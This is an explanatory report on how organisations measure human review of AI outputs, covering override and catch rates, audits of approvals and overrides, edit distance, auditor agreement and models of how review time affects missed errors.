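# Metrics for Human Review of AI Outputs

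## How people review AI outputs and what is measured

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. An output can be a draft, label, code change or recommendation. For example, a bank analyst may edit a credit memo that a language model drafted, a support agent may decide whether to send a suggested reply, or a moderator may confirm or remove the label that a classifier put on an image. Organisations that do a lot of this work use metrics to manage it. They measure whether the final result is right, how much time and money the checking takes, how often people change something, whether the review is worth doing, and whether it improves over time. Software can record clicks and minutes almost for free, but finding out whether a result was right usually requires paying a second person to check it.

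### From output to decision

A rule decides whether a person reviews a new output. Amazon's review service, A2I, is a well-documented example, although Amazon Web Services (AWS) closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, reviewers receive either the predictions in which the model has low confidence or a random sample. AWS's *JSON Schema for Human Loop Activation Conditions in Amazon Augmented AI* describes the rules for a system that reads paper forms. A form can go to a reviewer because the model's confidence in a field falls below a threshold, because an expected field is missing, or because it was randomly selected, and customers can combine these conditions. One example sends a reviewer every pay date with a confidence score below 60 and 5% of those above 90, so no one reviews a pay date scored at 75.

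The rule for routing outputs to reviewers determines review coverage (the share of outputs that a person reviews) and case mix (the difficulty and types of the reviewed outputs) before any review begins. If the confidence scores are any good, outputs selected for low confidence will be harder than the system's outputs as a whole, and their error rate will overstate the system's overall error rate. Only a random sample of all outputs avoids this.

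The reviewer then approves the output, edits it, rejects it or escalates it to someone else. An override is any reviewer action that changes or rejects an output. For agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools, the output under review is a proposed action. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes how a developer can let read-only database queries run and pause only the ones that would change data. The queries that run without review are not approvals, and a team that counts them as approvals will report a lower override rate even though its reviewers behave no differently. The toolkit also lets the reviewer "respond", which means answering a question that the agent asked, and this is neither an approval nor an override. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, describes escalation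 as a pathway with set triggers, named people and response times. An escalated output counts as neither an approval nor an override until one of those people decides.

Each step leaves a different trace, and some of the measures need a trace that the review software does not keep.

| Step | What the record holds | What it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| The system produces an output | The model's response and version | Comparison of model versions |
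| A rule routes it | The condition that sent it to a person | Review coverage, case mix |
| A reviewer works on it | Start and submission times, active seconds, reviewer ID | Review time, reviewer load |
| The reviewer decides | The reviewer's answer, edits, reasons | Override rate, size of edits |
| Someone checks later | Whether the output was right, when a defect surfaced, how severe it was | Catch rate, missed errors, final error rate |
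| The developer retrains the model | Which decisions became training data | Learning |

AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data* covers the first four rows. In its sample record, a reviewer accepted a task at 18:59:15 and submitted it 43 seconds later, with 40.5 seconds of active work. The record has the model's response and the reviewer's answer but no "override" field, so an analyst has to compare the two to find overrides. Image-moderation records keep only positive answers, so a reviewer's "No content" selection is not recorded and a rejection looks like a blank.

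*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a log for AI-generated research work such as code changes. The log would record whether and how a person reviewed the output, how much AI helped with that review, what defects were found, how severe they were, and when they were found. The timing distinguishes defects caught during review from missed errors, which surface in production after a reviewer has approved the output.

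Finally, reviewers' decisions may be used to train the model. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb with 40 customer-support agents and more than 5,000 cases. For each query, the agents saw two suggested replies. They marked which they preferred, whether they adopted it and why, which reference material was relevant and what was missing. Airbnb retrained its models on these answers and cut the update cycle from three months to weeks. In such a system, a careless approval sends a customer a wrong reply and also adds a bad example to the training data. Airbnb partly guarded against this by having human experts and a language model compare the agents' annotations with the replies they had sent to customers, and by filtering out doubtful examples before training.

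### Four possible results

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer approves or overrides it. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 outputs at 3 minutes each, and 100 of them are wrong. The model error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before review, is then 10%.

| | Approved | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong output** | 40 missed errors | 60 caught | 100 |
| **Right output** | 882 | 18 false corrections | 900 |
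| **Total** | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The override rate is 78 out of 1,000, or 7.8%. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct or reject, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The final error rate is the share of outputs still wrong after review. If each caught error ends up right and each false correction makes a right output wrong, 40 + 18 = 58 outputs are wrong, or 5.8%. Both assumptions are simplifications, because a reviewer can replace one mistake with another or rewrite a good sentence without harming it. If all 18 false corrections were harmless, the final error rate would be 4%. The review took 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours.

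The two kinds of reviewer error go by various names. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that review software patches, uses "false success" for the share of wrong patches that the reviewer accepts and "false alarm" for the share of correct patches that it rejects. Here those would be 40% and 2%. The paper uses "balanced agreement" for the mean of the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of correct patches accepted, which here would be the mean of 60% and 98%, or 79%.

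The averaging shows more clearly how much reviewers improve on approving everything unread. A reviewer who approves every output without reading it is right about 90% of them, because 90% are fine. The reviewers in the example are right about 942 of 1,000, or 94.2%, which looks like a small improvement for 50 hours of work. On balanced agreement, the reviewer who reads nothing scores 50% and the reviewers in the example score 79%.

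A review log alone provides only the bottom row of the table, 922 and 78. Many pairs of rows add up to those totals, so the same override rate can result from quite different situations.

### Five families of measures

There is no standard way to group these metrics. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) piloted an evaluation scheme, *EnterpriseVal*, at a global bank. It sorts its metrics into six families, including human oversight, and ties each family to a question that someone has to answer before deployment. Five families are enough for the review step itself.

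Quality measures track whether results are right. The main ones are the model error rate, the catch rate and the final error rate, and all three require an answer from a source other than the reviewer being tested. One source is planted errors, which are known wrong outputs that a manager adds to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Another is a blind audit, in which someone reviews a random sample again without knowing the first decision. Ali and colleagues define their catch rate on planted errors. They argue that a "human in the loop" is a component whose performance someone has to measure, and that its presence alone does not make an imperfect system safe. They guess that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the defects in fluent drafts with citations, but the pilot did not test this.

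Efficiency measures cover the time review takes: minutes per output, total hours, and how long outputs wait in the queue. Review software supplies these figures most readily. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview*, on a service for checking data from documents, lists efficiency analytics by task and by individual reviewer. Review time per error removed is more informative. In the example, 50 hours of review reduced the number of wrong results from 100 to 58, which is about 71 minutes per error removed.

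Intervention measures show how often and how much reviewers change AI outputs. They include the override rate, the escalation rate and edit distance. Edit distance is usually the number of edits divided by the length of the corrected text, so 12 word changes in a corrected text of 240 words come to 5%. These measures describe what reviewers did but not whether they were right to do it, which is a question of quality.

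Value measures compare the whole arrangement with having no review or with having no AI. In the example, the team spends 50 hours on review, and the final error rate is 5.8% instead of 10%. There is no such comparison with using no AI, because nobody has timed or audited the same work done by hand. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that time saved only makes sense as a comparison of two complete workflows, each followed until someone uses the result, with a blind audit of the final work in both. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI-drafted brief, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads and approves it in six minutes, which saves more time but leaves both wrong figures for somebody else to deal with.

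Time saved and the change in final errors should therefore be reported together. The break-even cost of a missed error combines them in one number. It is the cost per extra missed error at which the time saved stops being worth it. Ali and colleagues propose a yearly monetary value that subtracts the cost of review time and of the errors that reviewers miss. The idea is sound, but the formula needs correcting. As printed, it subtracts review time twice, first in calculating the time saved and again as a separate cost. It also estimates the remaining errors as the model's error rate times the share that reviewers miss. With the example's figures, that is 10% × 40% = 4%, which leaves out the 18 errors that the reviewers introduced.

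The learning family of metrics covers the model and the reviewer. The most reliable measure for the model is its error rate on a reference set, a fixed set of cases with independently established answers, run again for each version. A less reliable measure is how often people adopt its suggestions. In the Airbnb pilot, adoption rose by 4.5% against the baseline. That could mean that the replies improved or that agents became more compliant, though Zhao and colleagues also report gains on separate tests of retrieval and correctness, which give some support to the first explanation. For the reviewer, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with generative models that build, defend and test software, recommends periodically measuring how many planted faults a person catches without the machine's help. A falling figure would mean that the reviewer is losing the skill needed for review.

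### Why the families move together

All five depend on the reviewer's attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. In the example, reviewing 1,000 outputs for 3 minutes each takes 50 hours. If the team has only 40 hours, either 200 outputs go out unreviewed or each one gets 2 minutes 24 seconds, and the chance of detecting an error falls in both cases. Faster review can therefore improve the efficiency figures while lowering the catch rate and the override rate and putting more wrong approvals into the training data.

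A machine's suggestion influences the judgment of the person checking it, even when they have enough time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such suggestions without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In older research on automation, such as in aviation, people both overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice.

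*Bias in the Loop* (2025), which deals with people who check AI-generated suggestions, defines anchoring as relying too heavily on an initial suggestion. Suppose a pathologist would have estimated 30% tumour cells in a sample, sees the system's figure of 60%, and enters 50%. This would be logged as a substantial override, even though 50% is much closer to the system's figure than to the pathologist's own estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a systematic shift of this kind towards the system's predictions in pathology, and time pressure made it worse. More experienced participants relied on the system less, which protects against bad advice but, as the study notes, may also lead people to leave good advice unused. In the two-by-two table, excessive distrust appears as false corrections.

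### Single outputs and totals

Reviewing individual outputs differs from monitoring a system's overall performance. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues distinguish human approval of an output ("in the loop") from monitoring with the option to intervene ("on the loop"). Their working group on recruitment considered a platform that matches applicants to jobs. A person can review one match and have it redone, but discrimination that builds up over many matches may not be visible in any single one. Correcting it also takes a different kind of remedy, such as retraining the model or redesigning the system. Aggregate measures, in turn, do not identify individual errors. For example, a final error rate of 5.8% does not show which 58 results are wrong.

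Totals also help check the reviewers. *LAAF* warns that review of each output decays into ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or the text is fluent enough, which no single approval can reveal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing. The lower the error rate, the longer a run of approvals must be before it is suspicious. At a 10% error rate, if errors fall independently, a batch of 20 outputs has about a 12% chance of containing no errors, so 20 approvals in a row are unremarkable. For a batch of 200, the chance is below one in a billion.

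## Theory: what counts of approvals, overrides and edits can reveal

Simple algebra shows how little a manager can learn about quality from counts of approvals, overrides and edits alone, and which extra data would help.

### One count, three unknowns

Every override is either a caught error or a false correction. Adding the two gives an identity that holds for any batch:

override rate = (model error rate × catch rate) + (1 − model error rate) × false correction rate

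The false correction rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers override. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, it is 2%, so the override rate is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.078.

The review log supplies only the left side. The right side has three unknowns, which one equation cannot determine. An override rate of 7.8% is compatible with any model error rate. The model could have made no errors, in which case all 78 overrides were false corrections, or every output could have been wrong, in which case the reviewers caught 7.8% of the errors. Less extreme combinations still lead to very different results. Team A below is the earlier example.

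| Per 1,000 outputs | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Caught | 60 (60%) | 45 (90%) | 70 (35%) |
| Missed errors | 40 | 5 | 130 |
| False corrections | 18 | 33 | 8 |
| **Overrides** | **78** | **78** | **78** |
| **Final error rate** | **5.8%** | **3.8%** | **13.8%** |

The final error rates rest on the same simplifying assumptions as before. Team C and Team B have the same override rate, but Team C passes on more than three times as many wrong results. If the false corrections are harmless, the gap is even wider, at 13% for Team C and 0.5% for Team B.

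Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose Team A's overrides fall from 78 to 49. The model's error rate may have halved to 5% while the reviewers worked as before, which gives 30 caught errors and 19 false corrections. Or the model may be unchanged and the reviewers may be catching 31% of its errors instead of 60%, which gives 31 caught errors and 18 false corrections. The final error rate is 3.9% in the first case and 8.7% in the second. A rising override rate is also ambiguous. Ahn (2026) warns in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

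Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count positive results from an imperfect test. Some of the positives are sick people and some are healthy people whom the test flagged by mistake. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a standard correction, which solves the identity for the true rate. In the terms used here:

model error rate = (override rate − false correction rate) ÷ (catch rate − false correction rate)

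For Team A this is (0.078 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10. A team that has measured its catch rate and false correction rate separately, for example with planted errors, can therefore estimate the model's error rate from its override rate.

The formula fails when the catch rate equals the false correction rate, because a reviewer who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often produces the same override rate however good the model is. The estimate is also very unstable when the two rates are close. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgments of teaching videos. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI output was a planted error and 17% where it was right. At these rates, one extra percentage point of revisions would raise the estimated error rate by 25 points. The experts' stated disagreement was a much better signal, since they disagreed with 44% of the planted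 errors and 10% of the correct outputs.

Even when the two rates are far apart, the estimate can be imprecise. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's false-positive rate, because the validation data included only 32 people without HIV. A team that measured its false correction rate on only 32 right outputs would have the same problem with precision.

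The rates measured in the test must also hold in daily work. If Team A used the 44% and 10% from *EduPanel*, its estimated model error rate would be −6.5%, which is impossible, so those rates do not describe its reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes checking this directly by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted ones. A ratio above 1 means the planted errors were easier to catch.

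### Auditing both piles

A blind audit of real outputs avoids the question of whether test results carry over to real outputs. Auditing a random sample of overrides gives their precision, the share of overridden outputs that were wrong, and auditing a random sample of approvals gives the share of approved outputs that were wrong.

Lawyers call this second share elusion. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, sometimes from a collection of millions. Software and junior lawyers sort the collection, and some relevant documents end up in the discard pile. Finding a relevant document corresponds to catching a wrong output, so recall, the share of relevant documents found, corresponds to the catch rate. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of relevant documents among those that nobody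 reviewed. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case in which the elusion test also covered documents that reviewers had read and judged irrelevant, which makes it closer to an audit of approvals.

Elusion is easy to confuse with what Ali and colleagues call the false acceptance rate, which divides the same missed errors by the number of wrong outputs. Team A's 40 missed errors give a false acceptance rate of 40% (40 out of 100) but an elusion of 4.3% (40 out of 922), so a report that gives only the elusion makes the reviewers look much better.

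Together, the two audits provide an estimate of the catch rate:

catch rate = (overrides × precision) ÷ (overrides × precision + approvals × elusion)

Suppose Team A processes ten batches, or 10,000 outputs, with 780 overrides and 9,220 approvals. An auditor checks 200 overrides and finds that 154 of the outputs were wrong, a precision of 77%. The auditor also checks 500 approvals and finds 22 wrong, an elusion of 4.4%. The team therefore caught about 780 × 0.77 = 601 errors and missed about 9,220 × 0.044 = 406, so the catch rate is 601 ÷ 1,007, or about 60%. The two audits are also enough to estimate the other two unknowns. The model error rate is about 10%, and the team made about 179 false corrections, roughly 2% of the right outputs.

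Auditing only the overrides can be misleading because it finds only the errors that reviewers caught, so every team appears to have a 100% catch rate. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. Ranking the three teams by precision alone also reverses their order by final results. Team C has the highest precision (90%) but the worst results, Team A is in the middle (77%), and Team B has the lowest precision (58%) but the best results. Team B's reviewers override outputs on weaker suspicion, so they catch nearly all errors but make more unnecessary changes.

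A milder form of the bias appears when a team audits overrides and approvals at different rates and then pools the findings. If Team A rechecks all 78 overrides and a tenth of its 922 approvals, it will find 60 caught errors and about 4 missed ones. Pooling them gives a catch rate of 60 ÷ (60 + 4), or 94%. But each missed error in the sample represents ten among all the approvals, so the correct rate is 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 60%.

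The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois addressed the legal version of this problem in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), where it set out an audit for document reviews that use software. The audit requires random samples of 500 documents that the review found relevant, 500 that human reviewers judged irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded from human review. An expert then judges all 3,000 in one mixed set, without knowing which group a document came from or how it was judged before. The recall formula scales each sample up to the size of its group, as in the calculation above. The order describes a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it does not treat the number as decisive, because the importance of the missed documents also counts. Missing a near-duplicate matters less than missing new evidence.

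An AI review process also needs the third sample whenever reviewers don't see every output, because some wrong outputs may never reach them. Grossman and Cormack (2021) point out in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that losses compound across successive filters. If a routing rule sends 70% of the wrong outputs to reviewers, and the reviewers catch 60% of those, the process catches 42% of all wrong outputs.

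Failing to sample every pile can change the recall estimate drastically. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by an executive at a litigation-services company, gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software has set aside 4 million unread. A sample of the unread pile suggests that it contains 80,000 relevant documents, so recall seems to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Samples of the other two piles then show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, as are 300,000 of those marked irrelevant. Recall is actually 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

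The author has a commercial interest in thorough audits, but the article also quotes a real case from the law firm Redgrave. One document-review tool reported 100% recall based on a sample of its own discard pile. A blind expert check of a random sample from the whole collection put the recall of the full process, including the human reviewers, at 64%. The reviewers had discarded relevant documents, which a sample of the software's discard pile could not include.

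### How much a sample can prove

If an audit of n randomly chosen approved outputs finds no errors, the error rate among all approved outputs is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. It holds because, if a share p of all approved outputs is wrong, the chance that all n audited ones are right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n.

If Team B audits 200 of its 922 approvals, it has about a 29% chance of finding none of its five missed errors. If it finds none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of approvals with errors, or about 14 missed errors. With 45 caught errors, the catch rate could then be as low as 76%, so a clean audit of 200 approvals cannot establish a catch rate of 90%.

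Small audits prove little about rare errors. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, a recheck of 40 judgments found no disagreement. The paper puts the upper limit on the disagreement rate at about 7% and notes that this is far too high to support an error rate of around 0.5%. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take about 600 items with no disagreement. The rechecker was another AI model, so the paper counts the result only as agreement between models, which may share the same mistakes.

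Larger samples can also mislead. Grossman and Cormack criticise vendors who advertise samples of 385 or 2,400 documents as having a margin of error of 5 or 2 percentage points. That margin applies to a share of the whole sample, but recall depends only on the relevant documents in it, which may be few, so its margin can be several times larger. The catch rate likewise depends only on the wrong outputs. At a 10% model error rate, a random sample of 385 outputs contains about 38 wrong ones, and a catch rate of 60% measured on those has a margin of about 16 points.

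Redgrave's audit had this problem. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, report that the expert's sample of 1,000 documents included only 73 relevant ones. The 95% confidence interval around the 64% recall therefore ran from 52% to 75%.

In a two-pile audit, most of the uncertainty usually comes from the approvals, because a few errors in the sample represent hundreds in the pile. Team A's 22 errors in 500 approvals are compatible with an elusion between roughly 3% and 6.5%, and that range alone puts the catch rate between about 50% and 69%. It therefore makes sense to sample mostly approvals, much as the Illinois court took 2,500 of its 3,000 documents from outside the pile that the review had found relevant. The method used to calculate the interval also matters. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*,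 found that one method based on a normal approximation often produces intervals that contain the true recall less frequently than they should.

Teams that cannot do so many expert checks can combine fewer of them with a cheaper automated judge. Ali and colleagues use prediction-powered inference, in which an AI judge scores every output, people score a random subset, and the difference between their scores on that subset is used to correct the judge's overall figure. Suppose a judge marks 8% of all 9,220 approvals as wrong. On the 500 that the auditor also checked, the judge marks 7.8% as wrong and the auditor 4.4%. The judge overcounts by 3.4 points, so the corrected elusion is 4.6%. The correction removes the judge's bias however bad the judge is, but it saves human effort only if the judge's scores correlate fairly well with the auditor's.

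### Edit distance

An edit log looks more informative than a count of overrides, because it records how much the reviewer changed. A common measure is the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which comes from machine translation. An editor makes the fewest changes that give a machine translation the right meaning and fluent wording. The score is then:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected text

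An insertion, deletion or substitution affects one word. A shift moves a run of neighbouring words and counts as one edit, however long the run is.

The formula gives every edit the same weight, whatever its consequences. Here are two corrections to an AI-drafted instruction for a patient whose correct dose is 5 mg:

| AI draft | Corrected text | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 50 mg of the medicine once daily with food | Take 5 mg of the medicine once daily with food | 1 | 10% |
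| Take 5 mg of the medicine once daily with food | Take 5 mg of this drug once daily with meals | 3 | 30% |

The harmless rewording scores three times as high as the correction of a tenfold overdose, which would score 0.4% in a 240-word letter. A manager who sorted the month's letters by edit distance to find the model's worst failures would see that letter near the bottom of the list.

HTER limits this problem by requiring the editor to make only necessary changes. Reviewers in ordinary work usually have no such instruction, so their edits mix corrections with matters of taste. The scores also depend on the software. Moving "once daily" to the start of the sentence is one shift, or 10%. A tool that does not recognise shifts counts the same move as two deletions and two insertions, or 40%. Two departments with different tools therefore cannot compare their averages.

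A low edit distance is also ambiguous, because an output approved unchanged scores zero whether it was right or the reviewer missed an error. Anchoring also makes edits smaller than they should be, as with the pathologist described earlier. Edit distance is a reasonable rough indicator of how much reviewers rewrite, but to use it to measure quality, a team would have to record separately whether each edit changed a fact, a number or an instruction. The dose correction would then count as a serious edit, and the rewording would not.

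### Who decides what was right

All of these calculations assume that the auditor is right. This was a large assumption in Redgrave's data, where Cormack and Grossman report that the junior reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, while the expert rejected 61% of those the junior reviewers considered relevant. The two sides agreed on 32% of the documents that at least one of them marked as relevant.

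This is not unusual. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman list, the same overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 16% to 35%. Even when one expert judged the same documents twice, the overlap was only 60% to 81%. In 2021, Grossman and Cormack estimated that if one expert judged a whole collection and a second graded the work, the first would score about 65% on both recall and precision. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75%. A reviewer with a measured catch rate of 65% could therefore be excellent but interpret the criteria differently from an equally good auditor. Relevance is a matter of judgment, though, and experts should disagree much less about whether a drug dose matches the prescription.

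Auditor mistakes distort the estimated catch rate most when real errors are rare. Suppose an auditor marks 2% of correct outputs as wrong and makes no other mistakes. Among Team B's approvals, this adds about 18 false findings to the 5 real missed errors. Even if the audit of overrides is perfect, Team B's estimated catch rate drops from 90% to 66%. A second auditor should therefore confirm each error found among the approvals before anyone scales the number up.

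To find out how consistent auditors are, a team can have two of them judge the same outputs independently. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two people who mark nearly everything as right will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two auditors each mark 100 of 1,000 outputs as wrong, and both mark 50 of the same ones. They also agree that 850 are right, so their observed agreement is 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Ali and colleagues require a kappa of at least 0.6 before a measure can count towards a deployment decision, which in this example would take about 93% observed agreement. Under their scheme, if the graders fall short, the team revises the scoring rules and grades again.

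Auditors can have a high kappa and still be wrong. In an opinion column for the Hindustan Times, the engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that explains who is eligible for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. A reviewer who checks the eligibility rules passes the answer, while one who asks whether a citizen could act on it fails it. Reviewers told to check only accuracy can agree perfectly and all miss the omission. Their agreement on quality means little until someone has decided what the output is for.

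Agreement is especially weak evidence when the auditors have seen the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision. Tallam cites an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled texts with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions pulled their labels towards the model's, and the model then scored better against those labels. Grossman and Cormack make the same objection to audits in which the assessors know, or can guess, a document's earlier classification. No one can put a limit on the resulting error, and a bigger sample does not help.

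*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), on auditing clinical AI systems, describes a stricter way to build a reference standard. Annotators first judge whether the original decision contains an error that needs correcting. They can write their own correction before seeing a model's draft, which stays hidden until they have locked their judgments of what the AI system did next. Large disagreements go to a senior physician who does not know which version of the system produced the decision. Annotators may also answer "cannot determine", which the protocol never counts as a finding that the decision was safe.

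Keeping such a category changes the reported figures. If the auditors cannot decide whether 20 of Team A's 40 missed errors were really errors, the team's catch rate is 60% when those cases count as errors and 75% when they do not. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on the standard.

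## Theory: review time, missed errors and the effect of targets

A team's catch rate depends on how long its reviewers look, although this report has so far treated it as fixed, as with Team A's 60%. A manager who wants faster review needs to know how many more errors will get through, and a simple model of checking gives a first estimate.

### How long it takes to find an error

Lijo takes the model from search theory, which B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. If someone searches steadily with no better idea where to look, the chance that the object is still undiscovered shrinks by the same proportion every minute. For a reviewer who spends V minutes on a wrong output, this gives

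catch rate = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. (This κ is a number of minutes and has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa.) Team A catches 60% of errors in 3 minutes, so its κ is about 3.3 minutes.

| Minutes per output | Catch rate | Missed errors per 1,000 outputs | Review minutes per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | – |
| 1 | 26% | 74 | 38 |
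| 2 | 46% | 54 | 52 |
| 3 | 60% | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 71% | 29 | 95 |

Each minute, a reviewer finds about 26% of the remaining errors, and so finds fewer than in the minute before. The curve here is based on only one measured point, so a team would have to measure its catch rate at two or more speeds before relying on it.

### The cost of faster review

Lijo's comparison of two complete workflows uses two quantities, time saved and excess missed errors. Time saved is the share of the old method's total working time that the new method does not need. Excess missed errors are the share of wrong results under the new method minus the share under the old one, both measured by a blind audit. Dividing the minutes saved per output by the excess missed errors gives the number of minutes per extra error at which the two methods break even. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through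 three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

Health economists compare treatments in a similar way, by cost per unit of health gained. Lijo prefers a break-even figure to a fixed price per error because a wrong number in a board memo does more harm than a wrong colour on a slide. The figure is unnecessary when one method is both faster and more accurate.

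Suppose Team A's manager cuts review from 3 minutes to 1 and the number of false corrections stays the same.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 3 minutes each | 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 50 hours | 17 hours |
| Caught errors | 60 | 26 |
| Missed errors | 40 | 74 |
| False corrections | 18 | 18 |
| **Override rate** | **7.8%** | **4.4%** |
| **Final error rate** | **5.8%** | **9.2%** |

The team saves about 33 hours and misses about 34 more errors, so the break-even point is about 59 minutes lost per missed error, ignoring repair time. If fixing a caught error takes 10 minutes, the faster team also saves 10 minutes on each additional error it misses, which raises the break-even point to about 69 minutes.

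The manager may never see the extra errors. Review hours fall by two thirds and the override rate falls from 7.8% to 4.4%, so the AI system appears to have improved. If the manager applied the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old catch rate of 60%, the estimated model error rate would be 4.2%, although the actual rate is still 10%.

Faster drafting makes it more tempting to cut review time. If a job takes 30 minutes by hand and reviewing an AI draft takes 3, the team can work at most ten times as fast, even if the draft appears instantly. Once drafting is instant, the team can save more time only by shortening review.

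### How much checking pays

Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should check. Suppose a missed error costs c minutes later on and a caught one costs R minutes to repair. The best policy depends on a cut-off:

cut-off error rate = κ ÷ (c − R)

If the AI's error rate is below the cut-off, checking takes more time than it saves. Above the cut-off, the best checking time is κ × ln(AI error rate ÷ cut-off). Team A's 3 minutes are the best choice if a missed error loses about 82 minutes more than a repair does, a difference that puts the cut-off at 4%.

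A reviewer who follows this rule and knows the AI's true error rate gets an odd result when the AI improves:

| Model error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Missed errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3 minutes | 80% | 40 |
| 10% | 3.0 minutes | 60% | 40 |
| 5% | 0.7 minutes | 20% | 40 |
| 3% | none | 0% | 30 |

The reviewer always checks just long enough to bring missed errors down to 4% of outputs, because the errors found by checking for another minute would not justify the extra time. A more accurate AI therefore shortens review but doesn't reduce missed errors until its error rate drops below the cut-off. Making outputs easier to check reduces missed errors. If links from each figure to its source halved κ, Team A's best checking time would fall to 2.6 minutes and its missed errors to 20.

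The rule leads to too little checking when reviewers trust the AI too much. Suppose Team A's reviewers believe that the error rate is 5% when it is 10%. They check each output for 0.7 minutes, which saves 38 hours per 1,000 outputs, but they miss 80 errors instead of 40. At 82 minutes each, the extra errors lose the organisation 55 hours, so it has a net loss of about 17 hours while the team's timesheets show a large saving. In general, underestimating the error rate by a factor of m loses κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per output, as long as the reviewer still checks at all. Too little trust wastes less time, about 10.5 hours if the reviewers believe that the error rate is 20%.

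These results depend on the assumptions that each output has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that there are no false corrections. They also depend on the reviewer setting a checking time in advance and treating the later consequences of a missed error as their own. That last assumption is doubtful in an ordinary workplace, where somebody else usually bears those consequences.

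Some of the results also depend on assumptions about how reviewers search. When Lijo tried other search curves, missed errors no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. They also vary if reviewers stop at the first error they find. In one such calculation, cutting the AI's error rate from 30% to 2% raised missed errors from 0.60% to 0.84% of outputs. The finding on over-trust holds for any search curve. A reviewer who overrates the AI never checks for longer and never misses fewer errors.

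### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked briefs containing nine financial figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Each brief was either correct or had one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine lookups covered all the figures. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes).

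With fixed budgets of one, three and nine lookups, the reviewer caught 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors. The returns diminish, as the model assumes, but nine lookups were enough to find every error, whereas the model's exponential curve never reaches 100%.

When the reviewer could choose how much to check and knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. But in 96% of 120 reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it made all nine every time.

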